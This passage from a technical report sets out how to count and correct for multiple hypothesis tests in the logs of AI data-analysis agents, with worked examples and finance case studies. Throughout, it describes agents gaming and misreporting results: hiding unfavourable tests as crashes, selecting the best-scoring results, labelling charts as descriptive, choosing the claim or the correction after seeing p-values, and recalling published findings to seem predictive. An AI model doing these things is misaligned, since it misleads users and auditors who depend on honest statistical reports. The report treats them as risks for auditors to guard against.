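This exemption is safe only if the crash has nothing to do with the result. A script might print an estimate and then crash while drawing a graph, so the agent has already seen the result. A script could also stop with an error whenever the estimate is unfavourable, so that every disappointing test looks like a technical fault. Suppose an agent starts twenty tests and fifteen end this way. Counting only the five completed tests gives a Bonferroni threshold of 0.01 instead of 0.0025, so a finding with $p = 0.006$ passes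 when it should fail.

The harness can prevent this by creating each entry before the test starts and adding the output and exit status when it ends. A crash then leaves an unfinished entry. *Reining in an Agentic Harness for High Energy Physics* (2026) recommends keeping the settings, tool calls, errors, retries and termination status of every run, so a reader can tell a scientific failure from a fault in the computing system. The charge should depend on the output that reached the model. If that output included an estimate or a p-value, the test should count even if the program crashed afterwards.

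An agent may also abandon a line of work because the early results look poor. The tests it had already run belong in the count for the same reason. If there is a good case for excluding an abandoned run from the count, its entry should still stay in the log. *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring* leaves its abandoned and invalid runs out of its 27 corrected tests but still discloses them.

The code for abandoned experiments should be preserved as carefully as the code for successful ones. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, a log entry links to a saved version of the code only if the agent adopted the change. For a discarded experiment, an auditor has to rebuild the code from the change recorded in the entry.

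## Which tool calls count as hypothesis tests

Even with a complete log, an auditor has to decide how many tests to correct for. Much of an agent's work is routine, such as loading files, drawing plots and checking assumptions, and a single call can return one p-value, dozens or none. Reasonable counts of the tests in the same log can differ more than tenfold.

### One log, three counts

Suppose a user asks an agent whether the burn drug works better than a placebo, and the harness logs nine calls. The agent starts with a correlation matrix of eight baseline measurements, such as age and burn size, which produces 28 p-values, one for each pair. It then regresses wound closure on treatment and patient characteristics, which gives 12 coefficients including the intercept. It runs three t-tests, which compare averages between two groups, on wound closure, scarring and pain. It also draws a boxplot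 of wound closure in each group and tests whether wound closure follows a normal distribution. Another t-test crashes without output, and the agent reruns the scarring t-test with identical code and data.

| Call | Completed statistical calls | Displayed p-values | Distinct tests of the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation matrix | 1 | 28 | 0 |
| Regression | 1 | 12 | 1 |
| Three t-tests | 3 | 3 | 3 |
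| Boxplot | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Normality test | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Crashed t-test | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Exact rerun | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | **7** | **45** | **4** |
| **Bonferroni threshold** | **0.0071** | **0.0011** | **0.0125** |

If the scarring test gave $p = 0.01$, the agent could claim an effect only under the count of four. If it gave $p = 0.003$, the agent could claim an effect under the counts of four and seven, but not under the count of 45.

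Overcounting makes real effects hard to establish. If a test has 80% power at a threshold of 0.05, its power falls to about 62% when the threshold is corrected for four tests, 54% for seven and 32% for 45, assuming a normally distributed test statistic. Undercounting lets false claims through, and their number depends on which claims the agent was free to make.

### Results that could become the claim

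Counting four tests is right if the user fixed the question in advance, because a correlation between age and burn size can't show that the drug works. If the user asked for anything interesting in the data, any of the 28 correlations could be reported as the main finding. If the 28 correlations are independent and none is real, testing each at the 0.0125 threshold gives a 30% chance of at least one false finding.

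The regression raises the same issue. Of its twelve coefficients, only the one for treatment bears on the question, and the other eleven adjust for differences between patients. But if the agent also reports that older patients heal more slowly, it has used the age coefficient as a test, and the count should include every coefficient it might have reported in the same way.

Counting printed p-values avoids these judgements but makes the total depend on the software. The Python library statsmodels prints three extra p-values with an ordinary regression, one for the model as a whole and two for the normality of its errors. Another library, pandas, prints a correlation matrix without p-values, but a reader who knows the sample size can still tell which correlations are significant. In a trial of 200 patients, any correlation above 0.14 or below -0.14 is significant at the 0.05 level.

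A diagnostic check, such as a normality test, usually supports no claim of its own, but an agent may switch from a t-test to a rank-based test after seeing the result. Counting the diagnostic would not correct for that choice. It makes more sense to leave the diagnostic out and count each version of the main test that the agent ran. If the agent ran only one, the count is one, even if the data guided the choice.

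Robustness checks are harder to classify. Suppose the agent names a main regression, then repeats it without outliers and with different covariates. If it will claim an effect only when all three versions agree, the extra runs create no additional false positives. If it can choose whichever version looks best as its main result, all three count as tests. The order of the log helps to distinguish these cases only if the agent committed to its main specification before seeing any results.

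A rerun adds nothing to the count if the code, data version and random seed all match. A rerun with a new seed counts as a new test, because a method that uses random numbers can return a different p-value, and an agent that tries twenty seeds can keep the smallest. A rerun on new data also counts. An agent that repeats the scarring comparison every week as more patients finish the trial gets another chance of a false positive each time. A crashed call counts only if the model received an estimate or a p-value before the crash.

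Bayesian analyses produce no p-value. They combine the data with a prior distribution, which describes the analyst's earlier beliefs, and return a posterior distribution for the effect. With a nearly flat prior and plenty of data, a 95% posterior interval that excludes zero corresponds closely to a p-value below 0.05. A rule that skipped Bayesian analyses would therefore let an agent search through them without having them counted. The harness could run the matching conventional test and count that.

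Comparisons of model scores should also count as tests, since an agent can select results by test score, as the systems that Luo and colleagues audited did. An agent that scores ten models against a baseline makes ten comparisons, even if it calculates a p-value for only one. Zhao, De Stefani and colleagues (2016), in *Controlling False Discoveries During Interactive Data Exploration*, recommend treating such evaluations as tests. These evaluations include cross-validation, which repeatedly trains a model on part of the data and scores it on the rest.

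### Charts as implicit tests

Zhao and colleagues focused mainly on people who explore data through charts. They had participants explore census data with an interactive tool, and within minutes everyone had found several insights, such as that people with PhDs earn more. Almost none of the participants used a statistical method to check whether the differences they saw might be due to chance.

A chart by itself only describes the data. Zhao and colleagues argue that it becomes a test when someone draws a conclusion from it or uses it to decide what to look at next, which people do most of the time. Their software, AWARE, therefore treats most charts as tests by default and charges each one to an error budget. It follows three rules, which the researchers based on watching more than 50 people explore data:

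1. A chart of the whole dataset is not a test.
2. A chart of a filtered subset is a test of whether that subset differs from the whole dataset.
3. Two charts side by side with opposite filters are a single test of whether the two subsets differ. This test replaces the one from rule 2.

In the worked example, an analyst, Eve, starts with a chart of gender across a whole census, which doesn't count as a test. She then charts gender among people earning over \$50,000, which does. When she puts the same chart for lower earners beside it, a comparison of the two groups replaces that test. She adds two more tests by charting marital status among people with PhDs, then salary among the unmarried people in that group. Finally, she runs an explicit t-test comparing the ages of high and low earners among those unmarried PhDs.

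AWARE counts four tests, although Eve asked for only one. She can delete the two intermediate ones if they were only steps towards the last. If none of the effects is real and the tests are independent, the chance of a false discovery is 9.8% for two tests and 18.5% for four. Letting Eve decide is reasonable when she wants to protect herself from error, but an agent under pressure to report something significant has a reason to call its charts descriptive.

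Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis*, measured how often people's impressions from charts are wrong. They used synthetic datasets so that they knew which patterns were real. Over 60% of the insights participants reported were false. Correcting for every visual comparison, including those that led to no insight, worked about as well as checking the insights on separate data. This is good evidence that analysts should be charged for charts they never mention.

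Showing people the uncertainty in a chart is an alternative to correction. Sarma, Pu and colleagues (2024) found in *Odds and insights* that it can lead to fewer false discoveries than making no correction. The 60% figure is specific to an open-ended request for reliable observations. Sarma and colleagues compare it with a study in which people used an exploration tool for specific tasks and got about 20% of the answers wrong.

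AWARE's rules need some adjustment for agents, because an agent often saves a plot for its final report without ever loading the image, and so learns nothing from it. An auditor can check the log to see whether the model received the image or the numbers behind it. Even if the agent in the nine-call log viewed its boxplot, which compares wound closure between the two groups, the total stays at four, because the t-test on wound closure already covers that comparison.

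A table of group means should be treated like a chart. If the table includes standard deviations and group sizes, the model can work out a test statistic in its reasoning without making another tool call.

Counting one test per chart may be too lenient. *Visual Data Exploration as a Statistical Testing Procedure* (Savvides, Henelius and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes multiple comparisons within a view from those between views. A heat map of 28 correlations, for example, is one chart but gives 28 chances to notice something. *The garden of forking paths in visualization* (Pu and Kay, 2018) recasts the problem in Gelman and Loken's terms. In those terms, counting one test per chart is at best a rough allowance for how a chart can change the rest of the analysis.

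### Which tests to correct together

People who agree that the nine-call log contains four tests may still disagree about whether those four form one family. Some researchers would not correct for them at all. The epidemiologist Rothman (1990) argues in *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons* that a test of a true null hypothesis has a 5% chance of a false positive whether the researcher runs one test or a billion, so false positives increase only because there are more tests.

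Rothman argues that adjustment protects against those errors but makes researchers miss real effects. He also rejects the assumption behind routine adjustment, that chance is the first explanation to consider for any pattern. He argues that empirical research starts from the premise that nature follows regular laws.

Perneger objects in *What's wrong with Bonferroni adjustments* (1998) that adjustment makes the meaning of a finding depend on how many other tests the researcher ran. That dependence can seem odd, because the patients' scars are the same whether or not the agent also computed 28 correlations. Perneger would usually prefer that researchers just describe which tests they ran and why.

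These arguments are strongest when readers see every result. If the agent reports all three outcomes with their p-values, a reader can see that scarring improved and that wound closure and pain did not. The arguments fail if the agent reports only its best result. Describing the tests also helps less when there are as many as agents tend to run, since few readers can judge how much weight to give one p-value listed among 300 others.

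Frane defends adjustment against a different criticism, which compares it to ordering 20 laboratory tests for a patient and learning only that some were abnormal. Frane replies that this describes a single overall test, whereas Bonferroni adjustment gives a result for each hypothesis. Bonferroni adjustment controls the family-wise error rate even when some effects are real. It also controls the expected number of false positives, which is a stricter standard.

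An agent can use that expected number to report a result without settling the dispute. Multiplying a p-value by the number of tests gives the expected number of p-values at least that small if none of the effects is real. *Dealing with multiple testing* (2020) includes a table of ten patient characteristics from a cancer drug trial that deliberately lets this product exceed 1, so albumin's p-value of 0.525 becomes 5.25. For the scarring result with $p = 0.01$, the expected number is 0.04 with four tests, 0.07 with seven and 0.45 with 45. An agent's report could give all three and state what each count of tests includes.

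In *Describing Data Requires No Adjustment for Multiple Comparisons*, Savitz and Olshan (1998) advise using hypothesis tests rarely and not basing them on p-values, which would avoid most of the problem. An agent that followed this advice could describe the difference in scarring and its uncertainty but could not call the difference significant.

For an agent that does make such claims, whether it needs a correction depends largely on how the claim is structured. If the agent would conclude that the drug works when any one of three outcomes improves, the three tests form a family. If it requires all three to improve, it needs no correction, as in the FDA's migraine example. If it makes a separate claim about each outcome and reports every result, a reader who cares only about pain can reasonably use the uncorrected p-value for pain.

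The argument for counting everything is that an agent can write its claim last. After seeing 45 p-values, it can write a plausible question to fit any of them and present the rest as background. If nobody fixed the question before the session, the safe family contains every result that the agent could have turned into a claim. Correcting for a family that large reduces power, which drops from 80% to 32% in the nine-call example.

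### Sorting decisions automatically

Sorting long logs requires software. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) uses language models to identify the analytical decisions in a large collection of analyses and work out which are alternatives to one another. A decision is not the same as a test, but this kind of grouping can reveal that two regressions are versions of the same test.

Balaji and colleagues took most of their material from *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026), in which AI agents carried out 4,946 complete analyses across three datasets. Each agent received a hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate, but chose its own data cleaning, covariates and models. Balaji and colleagues used 204 of these analyses, all on whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin, and added 19 by human teams.

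ForkSCOPE first sorts every line of a script by whether it carries out an analytical decision or does something else, such as load a file. It then groups equivalent decisions under a single label, called an option, and gathers competing options into a fork. To decide whether two options compete, it uses a model to check whether one competent analyst could use both in the same script. Reruns that an analyst declared as robustness checks are exempt. The software grouped 3,946 decisions into 777 options in 317 forks.

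When the researchers repeated the final grouping on identical input, the number of forks ranged from about 281 to 317. If a count of tests varied by the same proportion, the Bonferroni threshold would change by about 13%, far less than it would change if 45 tests were counted instead of four.

The groups can be unstable even when the total is fairly stable. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the forks from repeated runs agreed at 0.62. Common forks were much more reliable. All 40 forks that more than ten analyses reached in one build reappeared in another. People also disagree about such groupings. Two human raters agreed about 82% of the time on whether two pieces of code made the same decision, while two builds of the software agreed 85% of the time.

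A fixed list of categories would give more consistent results, but it can miss a lot. Bertran and colleagues sorted their agents' decisions with a codebook written for each dataset. Balaji and colleagues report that the codebook for the red-card data had 21 slots, and that 33% of the 1,120 items recovered from 207 analyses fitted none of them. Deriving categories from the code instead revealed choices such as searching through specifications outside the script the agent delivered, which a count of tests needs to include. The 1,120 items covered analytical choices of every kind, so a list of statistical tests might well leave fewer items unclassified.

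### Who should decide

A fixed rule gives the same count every time, and anyone can check it, but it makes errors because it ignores the purpose of a call. For example, the counts of 7 and 45 both follow simple rules, and both include the normality test and the rerun. A rule that looks for the names of statistical functions will also miss a t-test that the agent writes out as ordinary arithmetic.

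A language model judge can use the user's question as well as the code to determine that only the treatment coefficient matters, but its mistakes are harder to predict. Bertran and colleagues had a model audit the full transcript of every analysis, and it did not consistently catch conclusions that contradicted the direction of the agent's own estimate. Fewer than 1% of analyses contained this error, and ordinary code corrected it by checking the sign of the estimate.

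The results also depend on which model acts as judge. When Balaji and colleagues switched from Anthropic's Opus model to its Sonnet model in one comparison, the measured rate of decisions that appeared in the code but not in the written report roughly doubled. They had not established which model's judgements were more accurate. ForkSCOPE stores every model response so that a rerun gives identical output, but this does not make the judgements more accurate.

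The user can avoid much of the classification by declaring, before the agent sees the data, which test will support the claim. MPOG (2025), a research group on anaesthesia and surgery, suggests that researchers with several outcomes consider choosing a primary one instead of adjusting the p-value. If the user of the burn data declares the t-test on wound closure, a p-value of 0.03 on that test is significant without correction. The scarring result, with $p = 0.01$, is then a lead to test in another trial.

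A vague declaration offers much less protection. Bertran and colleagues gave all their agents the same quantity to estimate, but gave some a sceptical persona and told others to search hard for support for the hypothesis. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis differed between these groups by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset. Declaring the full specification, including the sample, covariates, model and test, leaves far less room for such a search.

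The declaration should also be made without knowledge of the results, which is hard to guarantee when an agent writes it. In pilot runs, some of Bertran and colleagues' agents recalled published findings from their training data instead of analysing the dataset. An agent that recalls which outcome was significant can declare that outcome as primary and appear to have predicted it.

Many sessions are too open-ended for a declaration. In those, a rule can count every result by default and let a judge model remove an entry only if it quotes the code that shows why the result could not support a claim. Unclear cases stay in the count, which reduces power somewhat but guards against false findings. Balaji and colleagues similarly had ForkSCOPE keep decisions separate in cases of doubt, and they accept that their totals are probably too high as a result. In the nine-call log, a judge could easily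 justify removing the rerun and the normality test, but the 28 correlations would have to stay unless the user's question ruled them out.

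## Correcting all logged results after the run

After the run ends and someone decides which tests count, the correction is mostly arithmetic. An auditor who has the total and every p-value can use finer methods than dividing 0.05 by the number of tests.

Suppose the log for the burn trial contains ten tests, any of which the agent could have reported as its main finding. From smallest to largest, the p-values are 0.003, 0.008, 0.012, 0.021, 0.034, 0.09, 0.21, 0.38, 0.55 and 0.81. Five of them are below 0.05.

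### Four corrections

The Bonferroni correction accepts a result only if $p \le \alpha/m$, where $m$ is the number of tests. Each true null hypothesis then has at most an $\alpha/m$ chance of a false positive. However the tests are related, the chance of at least one false positive cannot exceed the sum of these chances, which is at most $\alpha$. With ten tests the threshold is 0.005, and only the result with $p = 0.003$ passes.

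Holm's procedure also works under any dependence and is slightly more lenient. It takes the p-values in order, $p_{(1)} \le \dots \le p_{(m)}$, and compares each with

$$\frac{\alpha}{m-i+1},$$

stopping at the first failure. Once a result has passed, either its effect is real and only the remaining tests need protection, or a false positive has already occurred and another one cannot raise the family-wise error rate. In the example, the second p-value would have to be at most $0.05/9 = 0.0056$. It is 0.008, so the procedure stops after one success. Holm's procedure never accepts fewer results than Bonferroni, so the only reason to prefer Bonferroni is simplicity.

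Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed a procedure that limits the false discovery rate to a chosen level $q$. It finds

$$k = \max\left\{i : p_{(i)} \le \frac{i}{m}\,q\right\}$$

and accepts the $k$ smallest p-values. The idea is to estimate the share of false positives at each possible threshold. If the agent accepted everything up to 0.012, it would expect at most $10 \times 0.012 = 0.12$ false positives among three results, or 4%. Accepting everything up to 0.021 gives 0.21 among four, or 5.25%, which is too many. Three results therefore pass at $q = 0.05$.

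A result can also pass because a larger p-value meets its threshold. If the fifth p-value were 0.024 instead of 0.034, it would meet its threshold of 0.025, and the fourth result would also pass even though its p-value is above its threshold of 0.020.

Benjamini and Hochberg proved their result for independent tests. *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing Under Dependency* (Benjamini and Yekutieli, 2001) extended it to a form of positive dependence, in which a larger test statistic for any true null hypothesis makes larger values of the other statistics at least as likely. One-sided tests with normally distributed, positively correlated statistics meet this condition. The condition is harder to establish for the two-sided tests that agents usually run.

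For any other dependence, Benjamini and Yekutieli replace $q$ with

$$\frac{q}{\sum_{i=1}^{m} 1/i}.$$

The sum is 2.93 for ten tests, so the thresholds are about a third of Benjamini and Hochberg's, and no result in the log passes. This correction is usually stricter than necessary because the worst case that requires the divisor is rare in practice.

An adjusted p-value shows the same decisions in a form that a reader can compare directly with 0.05:

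| Raw p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg | Benjamini–Yekutieli |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | **0.030** | **0.030** | **0.030** | 0.088 |
| 0.008 | 0.080 | 0.072 | **0.040** | 0.117 |
| 0.012 | 0.120 | 0.096 | **0.040** | 0.117 |
| 0.021 | 0.210 | 0.147 | 0.053 | 0.154 |
| 0.034 | 0.340 | 0.204 | 0.068 | 0.199 |

The choice of correction can change which results pass. Benjamini and Hochberg reanalysed 15 comparisons from a trial of two heart attack treatments. The trial's investigators had reported lower mortality with $p = 0.0095$, without any correction. That result fails the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0033 but passes under Benjamini and Hochberg's own procedure, along with three others.

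The right error rate to control depends on what the agent will report. A single headline finding calls for a procedure that controls the family-wise error rate, such as Holm's. The false discovery rate applies to the whole list of discoveries, so its guarantee no longer holds if the agent reports only one of three discoveries.

All four corrections depend on a complete log. If the log contained only the first three tests, the Bonferroni threshold would be $0.05/3 = 0.0167$, and all three would pass. The corrections also depend on the final number of tests. If the agent resumed the next day and ran ten more, the threshold would fall to 0.0025 and even the first result would fail. Sequential rules don't require the final total because they set a threshold for each test as it arrives.

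### Why Bonferroni is too strict for most logs

Specifications run on one dataset use mostly the same patients and often the same outcome, so their results tend to be correlated. Suppose an agent runs ten versions of a t-test on 200 patients, each leaving out a different ten patients. Any two versions share 180 of their 190 patients, so their test statistics have a correlation of about 0.95. If the drug does nothing, the chance that at least one version is significant at 0.05 is about 10%, compared with 40% for ten independent tests. A threshold of about 0.02 would reduce that chance to 5%, whereas Bonferroni uses 0.005. If a single test at 0.05 would detect an effect 80% of the time, it would detect it roughly 70% of the time at 0.02 and 50% at 0.005.

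Real searches by agents show similar overlap. In *Can a search hold its own bar?*, Gençay (2026) had language models propose and test about a hundred trading strategies per run. Based on the correlations between their returns, a hundred strategies were equivalent to 6 to 8 independent ones by one measure and 10 to 32 by another. Dividing 0.05 by 8 instead of 100 would raise the threshold from 0.0005 to 0.00625. But using an estimated count like this isn't guaranteed to keep the error rate at 5%, and the two measures differ by a factor of up to five.

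*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) describes the same problem in comparisons of AI models on shared test questions. Eight models and five prompts make 40 combinations, and comparing every pair takes 780 tests. The Bonferroni correction becomes overly conservative here because the scores are strongly correlated.

### Rerunning the log on shuffled data

An auditor with executable code can measure the effect of the correlations instead of estimating a count. For the burn trial, the procedure is as follows:

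1. Take the code of all ten logged analyses and have each return its test statistic, such as the absolute value of $t$.
2. Shuffle the treatment labels among the patients. This breaks any link between the drug and the outcomes but leaves the relations among the outcomes intact.
3. Run all ten analyses on the shuffled data and keep only the largest statistic, $M_b$.
4. Repeat this $B$ times with new shuffles.
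5. Compare each original statistic $t_j$ with these maxima. Its adjusted p-value is

$$\tilde p_j = \frac{1 + \#\{b : M_b \ge |t_j|\}}{B+1}.$$

The shuffled runs show how large the best of ten results tends to be when the drug does nothing. Every shuffle goes through all ten analyses, which preserves the correlations between them. The correction is small if the analyses are nearly identical, because the largest statistic is then rarely much bigger than the others, and it is close to the Bonferroni correction if they are independent.

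Suppose the maximum reaches the statistic for $p = 0.003$ in 14 of 999 shuffles, the statistic for 0.008 in 37, and the statistic for 0.012 in 54. The adjusted values are 0.015, 0.038 and 0.055, so two results pass instead of one. A step-down version removes each analysis once it has passed and takes the maximum over the rest, which might also bring the third below 0.05. When the log mixes different kinds of test, the auditor can convert every statistic to a p-value and keep the smallest one from each shuffle.

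*Asymptotic optimality of the Westfall–Young permutation procedure for multiple testing under dependence* (2011) reports simulations of correlated tests with a target family-wise error rate of 5%. When the correlations followed one common pattern, the actual rate was 3% to 4% for the Westfall–Young procedure and below 2% for Bonferroni. When the tests were correlated in blocks, the Westfall–Young procedure's power was very close to that of an ideal procedure that uses the true dependence between the tests.

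Romano and Wolf's related method can use the bootstrap, which draws patients at random with replacement, so it also works where shuffling does not. Based on simulations, Arawjo recommends it for correlated comparisons, but only with at least 30 cases because it is unstable in smaller samples.

The computing time is usually manageable. Forty analyses that take two seconds each need about 22 hours for 1,000 shuffles on one processor, and several machines can easily share the work. More seriously, the procedure reruns a fixed list of analyses, so it doesn't correct for an agent that chose the list after looking at the data. The agent might have chosen other analyses on shuffled data.

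### When shuffling is valid

Shuffling works if, under the null hypothesis, every rearrangement of the labels was as likely as the real one. In a randomised trial this follows from the design, provided the shuffle copies the randomisation. If the company randomised patients separately within each hospital, the auditor must shuffle labels within hospitals. If it randomised whole hospitals, the auditor must shuffle labels between hospitals, giving all patients in a hospital the same label.

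Shuffling treatment labels may not be valid for observational data. If doctors gave the drug mainly to younger patients, shuffling removes the link between treatment and age as well as any effect of the drug, so the shuffled datasets no longer resemble the real one. The auditor could shuffle within age groups or use a suitable bootstrap, but both require additional assumptions.

The shuffle must also match the hypothesis. Shuffling treatment labels doesn't change the correlation between age and burn size, so it cannot show how large that correlation would be by chance. A log of unrelated questions needs a different shuffle for each kind of question. Shuffling labels and comparing raw differences in means can also give too many false positives if the groups differ in size and the drug makes healing times more variable without changing their average. Dividing each difference by its standard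 error largely solves this in large samples.

In *Can AI Do Financial Research?*, the number of significant results depended on how the data were shuffled. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether 38 accounting formulas found by an agent predict stock returns. When they shuffled the formulas' values among firms within each month, all 38 had a p-value below 0.05. When they shuffled the months of the returns, 33 did. Neither test corrects for the number of formulas, because each compares a formula with its own shuffled results rather than with the best shuffled result from the whole search.

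### A correction that takes the number of trials as an input

Analysts can easily simulate thousands of trading strategies on historical prices, so finance has its own corrections for searching among them. One of them, White's Reality Check, uses a bootstrap to test whether the best strategy is genuinely superior. As *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (2026) explains, the test accounts for every strategy examined, much as the Westfall–Young procedure does.

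The deflated Sharpe ratio, which Bailey and López de Prado published in 2014, needs only summary figures. A strategy's Sharpe ratio is its average return divided by the standard deviation of its returns. If an analyst tries $N$ strategies without any skill, and their Sharpe ratios have variance $V$, the best is expected to reach about

$$S_0 = \sqrt{V}\,\bigl(0.423\,z_{1-1/N} + 0.577\,z_{1-1/(eN)}\bigr),$$

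where $z_p$ is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability $p$, and $e \approx 2.718$. The deflated Sharpe ratio measures how clearly the reported strategy's own Sharpe ratio, $S$, beats that figure over $T$ periods:

$$\text{DSR} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{S-S_0}{\sigma}\right), \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1 - aS + \tfrac14(b-1)S^2}{T-1}.$$

Here $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function and $\sigma$ is the standard error of $S$. Including the skewness $a$ and kurtosis $b$ of the returns accounts for lopsided distributions and extreme days. The usual pass mark is 0.95.

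In *What survives honest evaluation?*, Gençay (2026) took $N$ from an agent's log. The agent, which ran on the older GPT-4.1, could test strategies only through a program that recorded every trial. After 102 trials, its best strategy had an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.69, well above the 1.15 from holding the same stocks. But the threshold had reached 1.21, so the deflated Sharpe ratio was 0.86, too low to pass. On four later years of data, the strategy's Sharpe ratio dropped to 0.18. If the log had contained only ten trials with the same spread, the threshold would have been about 0.75 and the deflated ratio about 0.98, and the strategy would have passed.

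The correction adjusts only for the chance of finding a lucky result by trying many strategies. It did not catch a strategy Gençay planted that used the next day's returns, which passed with a deflated Sharpe ratio of 1.00. Failing the correction is also weak evidence that a strategy is worthless, because a true Sharpe ratio of 0.6 takes about eleven years of data to establish even when only one strategy is tested.

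### How financial research with agents counts its trials

Gençay reports finding no earlier work on trading strategies from language models that corrected results based on the number of trials in the search. One agent framework requires a $t$-statistic of at least 3, but that threshold stays the same no matter how many strategies the agent tries.

Researchers who correct their results disagree about what $N$ should be. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) used all 545 trials in its log. With 139 days of test data, that set a threshold of 0.26 per day, or about 4.1 per year, which none of its strategies came near. *Verify Claims, Not Scores* (2026) used 14,580, the number of combinations of settings and random seeds that its design allowed, whether or not anyone ran them. Counting every possible combination guards against unlogged runs but makes the test stricter.

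*Equity Strategy Backtesting* (2026) allows for overlap between strategies by reducing the count to an effective number of independent trials. *Learning low-frequency temporal patterns for quantitative trading* (2020) notes that independence is difficult to determine. One remedy is to group similar strategies and count the groups. In Gençay's hundred-strategy searches, using the effective count would have lowered the annual Sharpe ratio threshold by 0.19 to 0.36. Gençay advises basing the decision on the full count and reporting the effective count beside it.

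Liu and colleagues applied the general corrections instead. Claude Opus 4.6 proposed 280 formulas over seven rounds, seeing the results of each round before the next, and 159 were significant at 0.05 in the predicted direction. The researchers narrowed these to the 38 formulas mentioned above, which still predicted returns when tested alongside one another. They corrected for all 365 formulas they had tested in the project, and 24 of the 38 remained significant under Bonferroni, 25 under Holm and 30 under Benjamini–Yekutieli.

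Benjamini–Yekutieli was the strictest correction for the ten-test log but the most lenient here, because its threshold rises with the number of significant results. With 365 tests, its threshold exceeds Bonferroni's from the seventh result onwards.

Correcting for 365 formulas is much better than ignoring them, but the p-values themselves are doubtful. The share of significant proposals rose from 44% in the first round to 78% in the sixth as the agent learned from the same historical data it was tested on. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest sceptics treat the formulas that pass as promising candidates. Passing a correction doesn't make a finding new, either. Only eight of the 38 formulas still earned a significant excess return after the researchers allowed for five well-known factors that explain stock returns.

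### What a corrected report should state

For the ten-test log, the agent might report that scarring improved with the drug ($p = 0.003$ before correction, 0.03 after Holm's correction for ten tests). It should define the family of tests, for example as every logged comparison of treated and untreated patients on any outcome, and list what it left out of the count, such as exact reruns. If it used shuffling for the correction, it should also explain what it shuffled and how many times.

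The user should choose the correction before the run. Otherwise the agent can try all four and keep the one under which three results pass. The report should include the p-values of the tests that failed, since Holm's procedure and both false discovery rate procedures need the whole list. With the list, a reader who disagrees about which tests belong in the family can redo the calculation. For example, if only the four smallest p-values came from tests of the user's question, the Bonferroni-adjusted value of the second result is $4 \times 0.008 = 0.032$, and it passes as well.

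## Charging each test to an error budget while the agent works

A correction at the end of a run comes too late for an agent that acts on its results during the run. Suppose an agent working on the burn trial gets $p = 0.004$ for scarring on its third test. It then checks whether the drug works better on deep burns and whether a higher dose reduces scarring further. Both questions make sense only if the first effect is real. The scarring result passes a Bonferroni correction for three tests but fails one for twenty, and by the twentieth test the agent has spent much of its effort following it up. Robertson and colleagues note that repeating a batch correction as the family of tests grows can keep reversing earlier decisions.

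An online procedure sets each threshold before the p-value arrives, using only earlier decisions, and never revises a decision. The simplest one gives the first test half of the permitted error of 0.05, the second test a quarter of it, and so on. The thresholds never add up to more than 0.05, which keeps the family-wise error rate below 5% however many tests the agent runs. But the tenth test has a threshold of only about 0.00005. Javanmard and Montanari (2017) point out in *Online Rules for Control of False Discovery Rate and False Discovery Exceedance* that discoveries late in the sequence become very unlikely.

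### Alpha-investing

In 2008 Foster and Stine proposed alpha-investing, in which discoveries refill the budget. The agent starts with an error budget, or alpha-wealth, of $W(0)$, which is at most $\alpha$. Before each test it picks a significance level $\alpha_t$. The budget then changes as follows:

$$W(t) = \begin{cases} W(t-1) - \dfrac{\alpha_t}{1-\alpha_t} & \text{if the test fails,} \\[2ex] W(t-1) + b_0 & \text{if it makes a discovery.} \end{cases}$$

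The agent cannot pick a level at which a failed test would deduct more than the remaining budget, and it has to stop when the budget reaches zero. With $W(0) = b_0 = 0.05$, a failed test at the 0.01 level reduces the budget by 0.0101. Four such failures leave 0.0096, enough for one more test at a level of about 0.0095. If that test succeeds, the budget rises to 0.0596 and the agent can keep testing.

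The charge takes this form because a test of a true null hypothesis fails with probability $1-\alpha_t$, which makes its expected charge $\alpha_t$, the same as the expected number of false positives it produces. The procedure can add to the budget after a discovery because it limits the proportion of discoveries that are false, so a longer list can contain more false ones.

Foster and Stine proved a guarantee for the marginal false discovery rate (mFDR), which is roughly the expected number of false discoveries divided by the expected number of all discoveries. This can differ greatly from the FDR. If an agent reports a single false finding in 90% of its runs and 200 real findings in each of the rest, its mFDR is about 4%, because the good runs supply nearly all the discoveries. Its FDR is 90%, which matters more to someone who reads a single report.

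### LORD

Alpha-investing leaves the choice of levels open. Javanmard and Montanari's LORD, short for "Levels based On Recent Discovery", sets them by formula. In the version that Sargsyan uses,

$$\alpha_t = \gamma_t W_0 + (\alpha - W_0)\sum_{j:\,\tau_j < t} \gamma_{t-\tau_j}.$$

Here $W_0$ is the initial budget, $\tau_j$ is the position of the $j$-th discovery in the sequence of tests, and $\gamma_1, \gamma_2, \dots$ are decreasing positive numbers that add up to 1. The first term spreads the initial budget over all future tests. Each discovery adds $\alpha - W_0$, which the formula spreads in the same way over the tests that follow.

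Since the $\gamma$ values add up to 1, the thresholds after $R$ discoveries total at most $W_0 + R(\alpha - W_0)$, which is never more than $\alpha\max(R,1)$. The expected number of false positives depends on the thresholds used to test true null hypotheses. Keeping the total of the thresholds within $\alpha$ times the number of discoveries limits the share of discoveries that are false.

Sargsyan illustrates the formula with the five attempts to improve a wine classifier, using invented p-values, a target FDR of 0.05 and an initial budget of 0.005. The sequence starts with $\gamma_1 = 0.0535$ and $\gamma_2 = 0.0116$. LORD deducts each threshold from the budget and adds 0.045 after a discovery, which gives the last column of the table.

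| Test | Change to the classifier | p-value | Threshold | Discovery | Budget afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Flexible curved boundary (RBF kernel) | 0.00009 | 0.00027 | Yes | 0.0497 |
| 2 | Rescaled measurements | 0.048 | 0.00247 | No | 0.0473 |
| 3 | Tuned regularization | 0.00001 | 0.00057 | Yes | 0.0917 |
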